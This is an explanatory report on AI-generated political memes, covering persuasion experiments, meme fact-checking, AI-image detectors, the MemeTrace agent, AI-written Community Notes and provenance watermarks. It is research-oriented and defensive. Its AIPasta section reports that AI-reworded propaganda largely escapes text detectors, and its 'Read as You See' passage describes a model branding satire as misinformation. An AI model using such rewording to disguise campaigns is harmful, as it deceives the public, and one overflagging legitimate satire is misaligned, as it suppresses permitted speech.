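Researchers can test whether a meme changes minds by choosing at random who sees it and then comparing people's answers. Likes and reposts do not show whether anyone was persuaded. Most experiments on political memes have used ordinary memes rather than AI-made ones, so they show what effects memes can have but not what AI adds.

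Zerback, Johann and Haas (2026), in *Can political internet memes influence information selection of young adults?*, tested 584 people in Switzerland two weeks before a national vote in February 2022. Participants were 18 to 30 years old, with an average age of 24.5, though the researchers call them adolescents. One proposal would ban tobacco advertising aimed at children, and the other concerned a tax on the capital that companies raise. Everyone read a neutral description of the vote. Some participants then saw two memes about one of the proposals, some saw two non-political memes with the same pictures, and the rest saw none. One political meme used the "distracted boyfriend" photograph, in which the man represented the Swiss state, turning away from the protection of children to admire tobacco advertising.

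The political memes raised interest in the issue by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and its perceived importance by 0.27 points. But when participants could choose an article to read, the memes did not make them more likely to pick the one about the issue over stories about the weather or the Winter Olympics. Zerback and colleagues found a gain in attention, which might help a campaign persuade people later, but they did not measure whether people came to favour or oppose the proposals.

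Memes can also make information seem less credible. In an online experiment with 900 people, reported in *From ‘just jokes’ to ‘biased truth’*, Yeon, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that memes about politicians were funny and engaging, but trivialised political information and lowered its credibility, even when it was true. Memes that criticised elites and sided with ordinary people seemed more credible for doing so, although viewers saw them as biased.

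A joke may therefore be a poor way to get people to believe a particular claim. It may suit a propagandist who only needs people to stop taking accurate information seriously, or one who can pose as the voice of ordinary people against a corrupt elite. Explosive Media's references to the Epstein files have some of that anti-elitist appeal.

### One message in many wordings

AIPasta, or AI-reworded copypasta, is supposed to make one campaign look like many independent opinions. Dash, Xu and colleagues tested it in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025), using posts from two real American campaigns. One claimed that the 2020 presidential election had been stolen, and the other that a group of elites was using the COVID-19 pandemic for profit and power. ChatGPT reworded posts that the campaigns had copied many times. The new versions used much more varied words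 but kept most of the original meaning.

The researchers showed 1,200 Americans a page of posts on each campaign. One group saw copied posts, another saw reworded ones, and a control group saw neither. In the first two groups, seven of the ten posts on a page repeated the campaign's message. An asterisk marks statistically significant differences from the control group.

| Change from the control group | Copied posts | AI-reworded posts |
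|---|---|---|
| Belief in the exact claim (six-point scale) | +0.01 | +0.13 |
| Perceived public agreement with the broad claim | +1.20 | +1.73* |
| Willingness to share a post | −0.19* | −0.06 |

The reworded posts made people think more of the public agreed, but they did not significantly increase belief across the whole sample. Copied posts made people less willing to share, perhaps because the repetition was obvious and annoying.

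Dash and colleagues directly compared people who saw reworded posts (AIPasta) with people who saw copied posts (copypasta) and found no significant difference in perceived agreement, belief or willingness to share. Only AIPasta significantly raised perceived agreement, but the rise from copypasta was about 70% as large. The experiment, which Daepp and colleagues cite for AIPasta's advantage, therefore does not establish that AIPasta gives a stronger impression of consensus.

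In an unplanned analysis, the reworded posts raised belief in the exact claims about 0.3 points more among Republicans than among Democrats. Republicans were already much more inclined to believe these claims. The result barely reached statistical significance, and Dash and colleagues tried several such comparisons, so it needs repeating with new participants.

Rewording may matter more for avoiding detection. Dash and colleagues also tested five AI-text detectors, which averaged between 51% and 64% in telling the reworded posts from the copied ones, compared with 50% for guessing. If more posts stay online, more people see them, even if each post is no more persuasive.

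The experiment used only text, so it does not show whether twenty versions of a meme would create a similar impression. People expect to see many versions of a popular meme, so variation might look more natural than it does in text. They might also see the versions as one joke that people are copying, rather than as twenty separate opinions.

### AI-made pictures

Research on AI images has focused on realistic ones. In *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action*, Bünzli and Eppler (2026) ran three experiments with a total of 2,580 people in the United States. Participants read a call for climate action, with or without an AI picture of a disaster such as a flooded city, then rated their willingness to make personal sacrifices on a seven-point scale.

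In the first two experiments, realistic pictures made people more afraid, sad and guilty, but did not make them significantly more willing to make sacrifices. The pictures also made people feel that someone was trying to pressure them, which provoked anger and counterarguments. The researchers think the two reactions cancelled each other out.

In the third experiment, people who saw only the text averaged 4.8 on the scale. Those who took the AI picture for a photograph averaged 4.9, and those who suspected AI or were unsure averaged 4.3. Suspicion may have reduced support, but people who already dislike climate campaigns may also be quicker to suspect a fake. The researchers could not randomly assign suspicion, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

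Combining everyone who saw the unlabelled picture is fairer. If the experiment's three groups were about the same size, these people averaged roughly 4.5, still below the text-only group, so the picture probably did some harm. The penalty may not extend to text, since *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports no significant loss for written policy messages.

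Most memes do not try to pass as photographs, which may spare them some of this resistance. Bünzli and Eppler also tested simple, schematic AI pictures. In the first experiment these averaged 4.6, compared with 4.5 for the realistic pictures and 4.2 for the text alone. This may lend some support to the Indian consultants who preferred cartoons, but the advantage was barely distinguishable from chance, and there was no significant difference in the second experiment.

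AI pictures can also help a cause. Bünzli and Eppler cite a 2024 study in which AI-made pictures of car-free American cities increased support for sustainable policies. The subject may matter as much as the technology, since people may welcome a picture of a pleasant street but resent one that seems designed to frighten them.

Attacks on a person may work differently. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes experiments in the United States and the Netherlands in which fake videos damaged politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised the videos were fake. This supports Alfano and Klincewicz's argument about the Lego videos, that an association can do damage even if nobody believes the scene. The support is indirect because a realistic video of a politician speaking is quite different from a toy Trump beside Satan.

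AI-made memes may also lead people to distrust genuine pictures. *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic* describes an experiment in which 1,800 people evaluated AI-generated and authentic political images that had circulated on social media. The study reports an AI attribution bias, in which people suspect authentic photographs of being AI-made. People who expect fakes might therefore dismiss a real photograph that embarrasses their side.

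### Does tailoring make a message more persuasive?

The best evidence on tailoring comes from studies of text and conversation, not memes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discuss politics with one of 19 language models, for about nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

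Some of the models received personal information about the participant. The simplest version gave the model the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it. Other versions also used details such as age, gender and party when training the model or choosing its replies. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, and no method added more than one point.

Other changes made a larger difference. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to use moral reframing, which means presenting a position in terms of the listener's own values, worked significantly worse than the basic instruction. This technique resembles what a propagandist does when adapting a message to another group.

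In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found, in two studies of controversial issues in the United States, that messages AI had customised for the recipient were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Together, these studies are good evidence that giving a language model a few facts about someone does not make it far more persuasive.

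They provide much less evidence about cultural adaptation. The generic messages were already in the participants' language and about their own country's politics, so people could understand them without personalisation. An unadapted foreign meme may make no sense to its viewers. The experiment by Zerback and colleagues suggests that understanding matters even within one culture. People felt less able to explain the political memes than the non-political ones, and those who understood the political memes reported more interest in the issue. Adaptation could therefore help a great deal by making a meme understandable, even if further tailoring to each viewer adds almost nothing.

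The chatbots persuaded best by making many factual claims, but a meme has room for only one or two. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and their most persuasive model made more than 25 claims in a typical conversation when told to use information. Even a fixed 200-word message moved opinions by about seven points, but a ten-word caption would probably move them far less. If a meme persuades, it probably does so through something else, such as ridicule or association, so results about factual arguments may not apply.

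### The experiment that would test cultural adaptation

No published experiment seems to have compared AI memes adapted to a culture with unadapted ones and measured whether either changed people's opinions. The studies by Zhao and colleagues and by Zheng and colleagues asked bilingual raters to judge quality. A test of persuasion would need people who know only the target culture, and would assign them at random to groups like these:

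| What the group sees | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|
| An unrelated meme | Opinions without the message |
| The message as a plain sentence | Whether the meme format adds anything |
| The original meme, translated literally | How well the meme works without adaptation |
| An AI adaptation | What automatic adaptation adds |
| An AI adaptation that a local person has corrected | What human review adds |
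| A meme on the same subject by a local person | How far the AI versions fall short |

Participants would see several memes among other posts over some weeks, then answer questions at the end and again a month later. The researchers should measure understanding, opinions, perceived public agreement and actual sharing separately, because a meme could affect one without affecting the others. They would also need to test several messages and more than one pair of cultures, so that a single good joke could not decide the result. To avoid spreading falsehoods, they could use true messages about public policy.

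Such an experiment would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between two groups, at the usual level of significance, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people, where σ is the standard deviation of their answers. If opinions on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 25, which is an assumption, detecting a difference of two points takes about 2,450 people in each group. Detecting 0.43 points, the gain from personalisation in the British experiments, would take about 53,000. Asking for people's opinions beforehand as well would reduce these numbers considerably.

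The meme experiments so far had only a few hundred people in each group, so they could easily miss an effect of a point or two. An effect that small would not make a meme powerful propaganda, but it could still matter in a close election if the meme reached enough undecided voters.

### Was Iran winning the propaganda war?

The popularity of the Lego videos encouraged the idea that Iran was winning the propaganda war against the United States. To Vima, for instance, ran a headline describing Iran as "gaining ground in the information war". This is reasonable as a claim about attention, since a small team's videos drew tens of millions of views in a month and news organisations around the world covered them.

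There is little evidence that the videos changed people's opinions. A view may come from someone who watched for a few seconds by accident, and it counts the same whether the viewer loved the video, was disgusted by it or already opposed the war. View counts also include people in countries that weren't involved in the war. No published experiment appears to have shown the videos to a random group and compared its opinions with those of people who hadn't seen them.

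Opinion polls could not easily show whether the videos changed minds. Suppose that 20 million American adults watched them and that each viewer's opinion shifted by two points on a 100-point scale. Across roughly 265 million adults, the average change would be about 0.15 points, which is too small for an ordinary poll to detect. The war was changing at the same time, so a larger shift in the polls would have many possible causes. The lack of a visible effect is therefore not evidence that the videos failed.

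People who change their opinions might not act on them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments in which conversations with AI had sizeable effects on political behaviour, but it also cites research in other fields where effects on attitudes and behaviour did not match. A video might make people dislike the war without changing how they vote, or give existing opponents a reason to do more.

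People who think memes are powerful can reply that most experiments measure the wrong thing. People see memes repeatedly for months, often from friends, and a meme may work through familiarity, mood or group loyalty without immediately changing a stated opinion. An experiment that shows participants two memes in one afternoon would miss most of this.

People tend to judge a claim as truer when they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect, and the effect is stronger when the repetitions are spread over time. Dash and colleagues showed their posts all at once, and they think real campaigns probably have a larger effect than they measured. That is plausible, but repetition can also annoy people, as the copied posts seem to have done.

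There is less evidence that affecting people's mood persuades them. The realistic climate pictures aroused strong emotions without increasing support. In the Swiss experiment, the non-political memes were funnier than the political ones but raised interest in the vote less. A funny video may still make people more willing to watch the next one, which would help an outlet such as Explosive Media build an audience.

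Some direct evidence on group loyalty comes from a field experiment by Galipeau (2023) that followed participants over time. Posting as crazytoms2000 in the forum thread *The impact of political memes*, Galipeau explained that left-wing memes did not make people more left-wing than the control group, and right-wing memes did not make them more right-wing. However, the memes did have a polarising effect on people who felt close to a party.

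An average can hide this kind of change. If one party's supporters move two points one way and the other's move two points the other way, the overall change is zero, but the two sides are four points further apart. The Lego videos could have had this effect on Americans by giving Trump's opponents another reason to laugh at him and his supporters another reason to resent Iran. That would help an operation meant to divide the United States, but it would do less for one meant to make Americans see the war from Iran's side.

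## Can the claims in a meme be checked?

Content verification, the first remedy Zhao and colleagues name, is easiest when the claim is explicit. A meme often leaves the viewer to supply part of the claim, so a fact-checker first has to work out what the claim is.

### Checking a meme about penguins and tariffs

In April 2025, people on X and Instagram shared altered pictures of penguins to mock Donald Trump's new tariffs. *MemeTrace* (Shao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a penguin sits in the Oval Office with Trump and threatens to soil the chair unless he removes the tariffs.

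A fact-checker would first look for the source image with a reverse image search, which finds copies and close variants of a picture online. The oldest may show the picture before anyone altered it. For this meme, the search would probably lead to a photograph of a real meeting. In the meme, Trump comments on the penguin's lack of clothes, which looks like a reference to Volodymyr Zelensky's visit that February, when a reporter asked why he wasn't wearing a suit.

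The next step is to put the implied claim into words. The penguin's visit to the White House is a joke, and the claim behind it is that the United States has imposed tariffs on a place with no people. A fact-checker can test that claim against the tariff announcement of 2 April, which listed Heard Island and the McDonald Islands, an uninhabited Australian territory, at a rate of 10%.

Last, the fact-checker publishes the result. It needs a sentence or two explaining that the scene is invented and the tariff is real, because a verdict of "false" would mislead readers about the tariff and "true" would not fit the picture.

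### Where the steps fail

If someone generates the whole picture with AI, an image search can find only copies of the meme because there is no original. Cultural adaptation adds to the problem because memes that make the same false claim to different audiences may use different pictures. An image search may not connect them, so fact-checkers would have to match the claims instead.

It is hard to state a meme's claim when the meme has two plausible readings. In April 2025, Trump posted a photograph of the hand of Kilmar Ábrego García, a Salvadoran man, with the gang name "MS13" marked on it. Viewers could take the characters as someone's interpretation of his tattoos, which is a disputed opinion, or as tattoos themselves, which is a factual claim that an unaltered photograph can disprove. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) recounts that Trump removed the ambiguity by insisting to ABC that the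 characters were really tattooed there, but most people who post memes never have to explain them in an interview.

Other memes make sense only with local knowledge. *UkrMeme* (Andrushko, Schmitt and Solopova, 2026) shows a Ukrainian meme with a caption in the style of a museum label, describing a monument to "Vladimir Lenin founding Ukraine" made of bronze, granite and Alzheimer's. An outsider might check whether Lenin founded Ukraine. Ukrainians would more likely see a joke about Vladimir Putin, who has argued that Lenin created their country.

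*MemeCULT-1K* (2026), a test with Bengali, Hindi and English memes, found that a brief note on a meme's cultural background could help a model explain what the meme meant instead of only describing the picture. But someone who knows the culture has to recognize that the note is needed and be able to write it.

A published correction can also fail if it doesn't reach the people who saw the meme. An English fact-check, for example, does little for people who saw the meme in Bengali.

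### Can software recognise an AI-made picture?

Many detectors look for traces of the generation process, such as patterns that appear when a model enlarges a small image. They score each picture and flag those above a threshold. A user can also ask a vision-language model whether a picture is real.

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detectors on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited pictures that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects.

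| Detector | AI pictures caught | Photographs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers (average of ten) | 28% | 12% |
| Vision-language models specialised in forensics (average of six) | 39% | 18% |
| General-purpose vision-language models (average of eight) | 52% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best overall | 60% | 2% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of AI pictures caught and the share of photographs accepted as real, so random guessing scores 50%. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 79%. One of the image classifiers averaged 95% on eight older tests but 61% on this one, so a high score in an advertisement or a research paper may be a poor guide to how well a detector works on the pictures people encounter.

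Small edits were especially hard to catch. In one case, someone removed two parked vehicles from a photograph to suggest that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 detectors correctly classified both the original and the edited version.

Captions helped some detectors and hindered others. For 126 of the AI pictures, Yu and colleagues compared the whole post with a version cropped to the picture alone. After cropping, the image classifiers caught 5 percentage points more of the pictures, while the general-purpose models caught 13 points fewer. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected a picture of a train that carried a watermark from the video generator Sora, but accepted it as news footage once the watermark was cropped out. The general-purpose models relied partly on the material around the picture, which can help when the caption is honest but gives a propagandist something else to manipulate.

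Detectors also struggle with pictures full of text. In *TextRich*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on posters, receipts, screenshots and similar pictures from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. Four caught fewer than 17% of the AI pictures. The fifth caught 81%, but almost none after ordinary JPEG compression, which social media platforms often apply to uploads. Commercial posters are perhaps the most similar to memes. A general-purpose model, Qwen3.5-27B, caught 77% of the AI-made posters but also mistook about a third of the real ones for AI-made.

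People working together are moderately good at judging whether pictures and videos are real. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied a Reddit forum where users do this. The group's verdicts were right 72% of the time in posts where the submitter supplied the answer. During the year, the group became more likely to call real material fake. Only 4% of users' reasoning involved tracing a picture to its source, the method a fact-checker would try first.

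*Déjà VAE* (2026) points out that detectors can harm people by labelling their genuine pictures as fake. It also found that a widely used test overstates how well detectors work outside the laboratory.

Even a perfect detector would not be enough to check a meme's claims, because genuine pictures can mislead too. *MMMMM* (2026) gives the example of a festival crowd presented as a political rally, which a detector would have no reason to flag. A detector could also correctly flag the penguin without establishing whether the tariff was real.

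Many memes also fall outside these tests because they don't try to look real. Yu and colleagues excluded obviously stylised artwork, which would include most cartoons.

### Classifiers for hate and persuasion

Other programs are designed to interpret what a meme means. *Demystifying Hateful Content* (Hee and Lee, 2025) describes a system in which a vision-language model first writes a three-sentence interpretation of the meme, including any prejudice it conveys. One program then converts the interpretation into numbers, and another does the same for the meme's picture and words. A final layer combines the numbers and classifies the meme as hateful or not. A human moderator can read the interpretation and see where it went wrong, which is useful because earlier classifiers often misjudged harmless memes.

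In *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how accurate such judgements are across languages, using memes from each community instead of translated American ones. The scores below are F1 scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash with English instructions, averaged over all the categories. F1 combines the share of hateful memes a model catches with the share of the memes it flags that are hateful, and a perfect score is 1.

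| Language of the memes | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.76 |
| Italian | 0.68 |
| Spanish | 0.65 |
| English | 0.65 |
| German | 0.64 |
| Bengali | 0.61 |

The table shows that good results on one collection are a poor predictor of results on another. It doesn't prove that Arabic memes are easier than Bengali ones, because the collections also differ in size, subject and categories. Instructions in the local language did not reliably help. GPT-4o-mini's score on the Arabic memes fell from 0.66 to 0.32 when the researchers gave the instructions in Arabic.

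Translating the captions first made results worse for every model. In one Arabic meme, a person in a lovers' quarrel complains in words that translate literally as "You made me hate girls". Arabic speakers would recognise this as harmless exaggeration, but the English version looks like hatred of women, and a model flagged it.

Andrushko and colleagues found a similar problem with persuasion techniques. They asked four models to look for 22 techniques, such as smears and appeals to fear, in two sets of memes. One set came from an English-language collection, with the captions translated into Ukrainian, and the other contained memes Ukrainians had made about the war. The best model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored 0.61 on the translated memes and 0.38 on the Ukrainian ones. Random labels would have scored 0.38 and 0.26, respectively.

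GPT-4.1-mini did about as well on the first set in the original English, so language was not its main difficulty. The Ukrainian memes required knowledge of the war, and many more of them used no persuasion technique. The models tended to treat harmless wartime humour as persuasion. All four models were fairly small, and the best ones of late 2026 would probably do better. But there is often no clear right answer, since even the two trained Ukrainian annotators agreed only moderately on the techniques.

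These classifiers do not check facts, so they can flag a smear that is true and miss a false statistic in a polite meme. Research on harmful memes has paid little attention to falsehood. Adak, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) tagged only four of the 484 harmful memes they collected for *MemeSense* as misinformation. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026), which used memes from X, 4chan and Weibo, concluded that AI is not ready to replace human moderators even for detecting hate speech.

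### Why most alarms can be wrong

Suppose a platform scans 10,000 memes, 100 of which are false propaganda. Its detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, far better than the results above.

| | False propaganda | Other memes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| **Total** | **100** | **9,900** | **10,000** |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms are correct, or about one in six. The detector rarely flags a harmless meme, but there are 99 times as many harmless memes as false ones. If a person needs 20 minutes to check each alarm, checking them all will take almost 200 hours, including 165 hours spent on harmless memes.

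Reducing false alarms helps a great deal. A detector with the rates that Gemini 3.8 Flash achieved on AI pictures would catch only 60 of the 100 pieces of propaganda but raise only about 155 false alarms, so 28% of its alarms would be right. The platform would have to decide whether the time saved justified missing the other 40.

Scanning memes that are more likely to be false also helps. If users had already reported the 10,000 memes and 1,000 of them were false, the original detector would raise 950 correct alarms and 450 wrong ones, so about two in three alarms would be right.

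### MemeTrace

A platform could use a slower, more careful program to examine flagged memes. MemeTrace, an AI agent that Shao and colleagues published in October 2026, researches a meme and writes a report on its origin, spread, meaning and possible risks.

The agent first reads the text in the picture and looks for similar memes in a database of 21,305 entries from the website Know Your Meme. A language model then judges whether the evidence is good enough. If it isn't, the agent runs a reverse image search and reads the five most promising pages. It can then search the web for names and events in the meme, with new search terms each time, until the evidence seems sufficient or it reaches a limit, normally five rounds.

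Three experts from the research team rated reports on 100 memes without knowing which system had written them. MemeTrace averaged 4.84 out of 5 for completeness and accuracy, compared with 4.13 for GPT-4o without search. Two raters from outside the team then scored reports on 20 of the memes. They gave MemeTrace 4.79, GPT-4o with its own web search 4.59, and GPT-4o alone 3.96. Most of the gain over GPT-4o alone therefore came from searching the web, and the specialised tools added a smaller amount.

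In its report on the penguin meme, MemeTrace identified the tariff announcement and the islands, while GPT-4o alone mostly described the scene. But the report does not mention Zelensky's visit, so it seems to have missed half of the joke.

MemeTrace's warnings are harder to use than its research. It labeled 44 of the 100 memes "disinformation". One was a collage about a fatal accident on a Florida highway. The report correctly described the accident as real but didn't identify anything false in the meme, so a moderator who acted on the label alone would not know what to correct.

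The agent costs about 13 cents and takes 111 seconds per meme. Examining the 590 alarms in the example would cost about $74, and several copies could run at once. Shao and colleagues likewise suggest using it only for cases that simpler programs can't settle. They acknowledge that the database has few non-English memes, and the text reader extracts only English. Blurring or cropping the memes lowered the ratings by about 12%, but nobody tested the agent on memes redrawn for another culture.

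### How Community Notes chooses a note

On X, contributors to Community Notes rate each proposed note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A simple majority isn't enough, because one political side could then outvote the other. Instead, the system estimates each rating with a model that in simplified form is

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here *r̂* is the predicted rating of note *n* by user *u*, *μ* is the overall average rating, and *i_u* measures how generously the user usually rates. The terms *f_u* and *f_n* place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the algorithm infers from past ratings. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) explains that this scale closely matches left and right in politics.

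The note's helpfulness score, *i_n*, stays low if only left-leaning users like the note, because the viewpoint terms account for their ratings. The score rises when people who usually disagree with each other all find the note helpful, and X shows the note to everyone once the score passes a threshold. The algorithm also pulls the score towards zero when there are few ratings, so a note needs about ten ratings to have a chance of being shown.

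Most Community Notes never appear. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system at SpaceXAI, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that 10.4% of human-written notes earned helpful status in June 2026, 9.0% were judged unhelpful, and the rest had no verdict. These figures already exclude undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. *Better with Experience* (2026) found almost the same helpful rate, 10.1%, for notes on health.

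The share of misleading posts that get a visible note is a different figure and is harder to measure. Some posts get several notes, while others get none because nobody noticed the problem.

A note can also come too late, because someone has to write it and then enough people with different views have to rate it. A joke about the day's news may circulate for little more than a few hours. Research cited by Miller and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, but this cannot help people who have already seen the meme.

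### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to connect AI systems that propose notes, though human contributors still decide which notes appear. SpaceXAI's own system, the Community Writer, quickly became the largest. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that became visible.

The Community Writer proposed a note first on 60% of the posts where someone else also proposed one. But people still have to rate its notes before they become visible, and it revises those that aren't visible after one hour and again after three. Writing is no longer the slowest step, so faster AI can do little to reduce the remaining delay.

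The number of notes becoming visible each day rose by 86% in the year after AI began writing them. Miller and colleagues argue that AI adds to what humans write, because 42% of posts with visible notes had only AI-written ones. That is probably true of many posts, but some people may have decided not to write a note because an AI had already written one.

Li and Bakker of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran an independent test from November 2025 to January 2026. Their AI system wrote 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, right and centre all gave the AI notes better ratings on average. But only 13% of the AI notes became visible, versus 18% of the human ones. The system received a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes often arrived later and collected fewer ratings.

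The results were less encouraging for memes, because the AI's advantage was largest on text-only posts and it had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. It did better on health claims, probably because it could find authoritative sources. A search engine is less likely to find such a source on what a new cartoon implies.

### Fewer professional fact-checkers

Community notes have partly replaced professional fact-checking. Meta has ended its programme with outside fact-checkers in the United States and introduced its own version of Community Notes. TikTok and YouTube have adopted similar systems.

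Users can cover more posts than a small professional staff, and accusations of bias are less plausible because users with different political views must agree on a note. Their notes can also be very accurate. In one study that Miller and colleagues cite, 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely correct.

But Miller and colleagues also cite research showing that volunteers' notes on common false claims tend to build on fact-checks published by professionals. If platforms stop paying for those fact-checks, both volunteers and AI writers may have fewer good sources. The loss could be worse in small languages, where one organisation may do most of the checking and few raters may be available to approve a note.

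### Propaganda with nothing false to correct

A more basic objection is that much propaganda makes no false claim. The meme of the sleeping minister, for example, uses the true unemployment figure. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) describes a meme that pairs the word "respect" with a dark execution scene. The message comes from the contrast, and neither the word nor the scene is a statement that someone could check.

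Community Notes has this limit built in. An AI writer can publish only after its trial notes pass a check by a program that predicts whether raters will find them helpful. The prediction depends partly on whether a note addresses the post's claims without giving an opinion. A note saying that a cartoon unfairly links immigrants with crime would probably fail, even if the complaint is reasonable.

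One response is to widen the definition of misinformation to include claims made without evidence. *Read as You See* (2025) prints a language model's reasoning about a meme that accused the media of dwelling on Trump's alleged racism and ignoring Joe Biden's. The reasoning was that the meme could count as spreading misinformation because it offered no examples or evidence. Almost no political joke comes with evidence, so a platform that applied this standard could remove most satire. Andrushko and colleagues warn against using software like their own for censorship or political moderation.

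Fact-checkers can be useful without dealing with every kind of propaganda. Many memes contain a claim that can be wrong, such as the false unemployment figure in the first version of the sleeping minister meme. A fact-checker can correct the number and leave voters to decide whether the minister is lazy.

Checking claims matters most in a crisis, when people may act on a false claim within minutes. Daepp and colleagues found that deceptive deepfakes are also more common at such times. Claims in a crisis are often concrete. For example, a person in Los Angeles can check a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire by looking at the sign.

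Software may be least reliable while an event is still unfolding. In tests by Yu and colleagues, Kimi K3 rejected a fake picture of the sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire, while GPT-5.6 Sol accepted it because the light and terrain looked right. The sign's survival could not have been used as evidence while the fire was still burning, and a phone call to someone nearby would then have been a better test than either model.

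## Can a mark of origin stay with a meme as it is copied?

To find out where a picture came from, a fact-checker usually has to start with a recent copy and work backwards. Provenance marking would make this easier, because the software would record the picture's origin when producing it. But people take screenshots of memes, crop them, change the captions and post them on other platforms, so a mark is useful only if it survives all this.

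### Content Credentials

Content Credentials are signed provenance data that a program attaches to a file. They follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose steering committee includes Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) explain how the standard works and where it fails. They wrote the report for Microsoft, which helped found the coalition, so they have no obvious motive to exaggerate the failures.

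Suppose someone uses an image generator to draw a politician asleep. The generator writes a *manifest*, a list of statements about the picture, such as which program made it, when, and whether AI made all or part of it. It also computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if even one pixel of the picture changes. The generator puts the hash in the manifest and signs the manifest with a private key, a number that the generator's company keeps secret.

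A viewer's software can check the signature without knowing the secret. It uses a certificate that links the company's name to a matching public key, and it looks for that certificate on a list of trusted signers. The check succeeds if

$$\text{Verify}(k_{\text{public}},\, m,\, s) = \text{true} \quad \text{and} \quad H(x) = h$$

Here *m* is the manifest, *s* is the signature, *x* is the picture as the viewer received it, *H* is the method of computing the hash, and *h* is the hash in the manifest. The signature condition shows that nobody has changed the manifest since the company signed it, and the hash condition shows the same for the picture. If someone edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program can add the edit to the record and sign the record again.

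A valid signature proves where a file came from and that it has not changed since it was signed, but not that the picture is accurate. If the White House had signed its altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, which showed the lawyer crying during her arrest, the signature would have been valid even though the tears were false. Young and colleagues write that trust in the content depends on how much the viewer trusts the signer.

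The manifest can also be wrong. A company that makes and signs pictures on its own servers controls what goes into the manifest. On a personal computer, the owner can alter the program that writes it, so Young and colleagues consider manifests made there much less reliable. The latest versions of the standard let a certificate show how secure the signing device was, but in early 2026 there was no agreed way to explain this to viewers.

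### Visible and hidden watermarks

A watermark is part of the picture, and a visible one may be a logo or a few words in a corner. Late in 2025, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo put visible watermarks on their videos, according to The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025). People can read such a mark without software, but they can crop it out with basic editing tools, as Google DeepMind (2023) pointed out when it introduced SynthID, a hidden watermark.

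Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe how SynthID marks pictures. It has two neural networks. The encoder makes tiny changes to the pixels of a finished picture, and the decoder looks for the resulting pattern. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use it with any image generator. During training, the two networks together try to solve

$$\min_{f,\,g}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))), +1) + \ell(g(\tau(x)), -1)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, f(x)) \le \varepsilon$$

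Here *x* is a picture, *f* is the encoder, *g* is the decoder, and *τ* is a random edit such as a crop or a change of brightness. The function *ℓ* penalises the decoder, in its first use for missing a mark in an edited picture and in its second for finding a mark that isn't there. The distance *d* measures how different the marked picture looks from the original, and ε is the largest difference allowed.

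A larger ε would allow a mark that survives more damage but is easier to see. Storing more information in the mark also makes it harder to keep it both invisible and durable. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, can store 136 bits, which might identify the generator that made the picture.

### How a detector decides

As a simplified example of how damage affects detection, suppose that a hidden mark is a fixed sequence of 20 bits. The detector reads 20 bits from a picture and reports a mark if at least 18 match the sequence.

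An unmarked picture can pass by chance. If each of the 20 bits is equally likely to match or not, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely results. One matches all 20 bits, 20 match exactly 19, and 190 match exactly 18. These 211 results pass, so an unmarked picture has about a one in 5,000 chance of passing.

For a marked picture, let *p* be the probability that the detector still reads a given bit correctly after copying. The chance of finding the mark is then

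$$P = p^{20} + 20\,p^{19}(1-p) + 190\,p^{18}(1-p)^2$$

| Picture | Chance that the detector reports a mark |
|---|---|
| Unmarked | 0.02% |
| Marked, with each bit correct with probability 0.95 | 92% |
| Marked, with each bit correct with probability 0.80 | 21% |

At a bit accuracy of 0.80, the average copy has 16 correct bits, but the detector's threshold is 18. Lowering the threshold to 16 would raise the detection rate to 63%, but about one in 170 unmarked pictures would then pass as marked by chance. A platform that checked 100 million unmarked pictures a day would get about 590,000 false alarms, compared with 20,000 at a threshold of 18.

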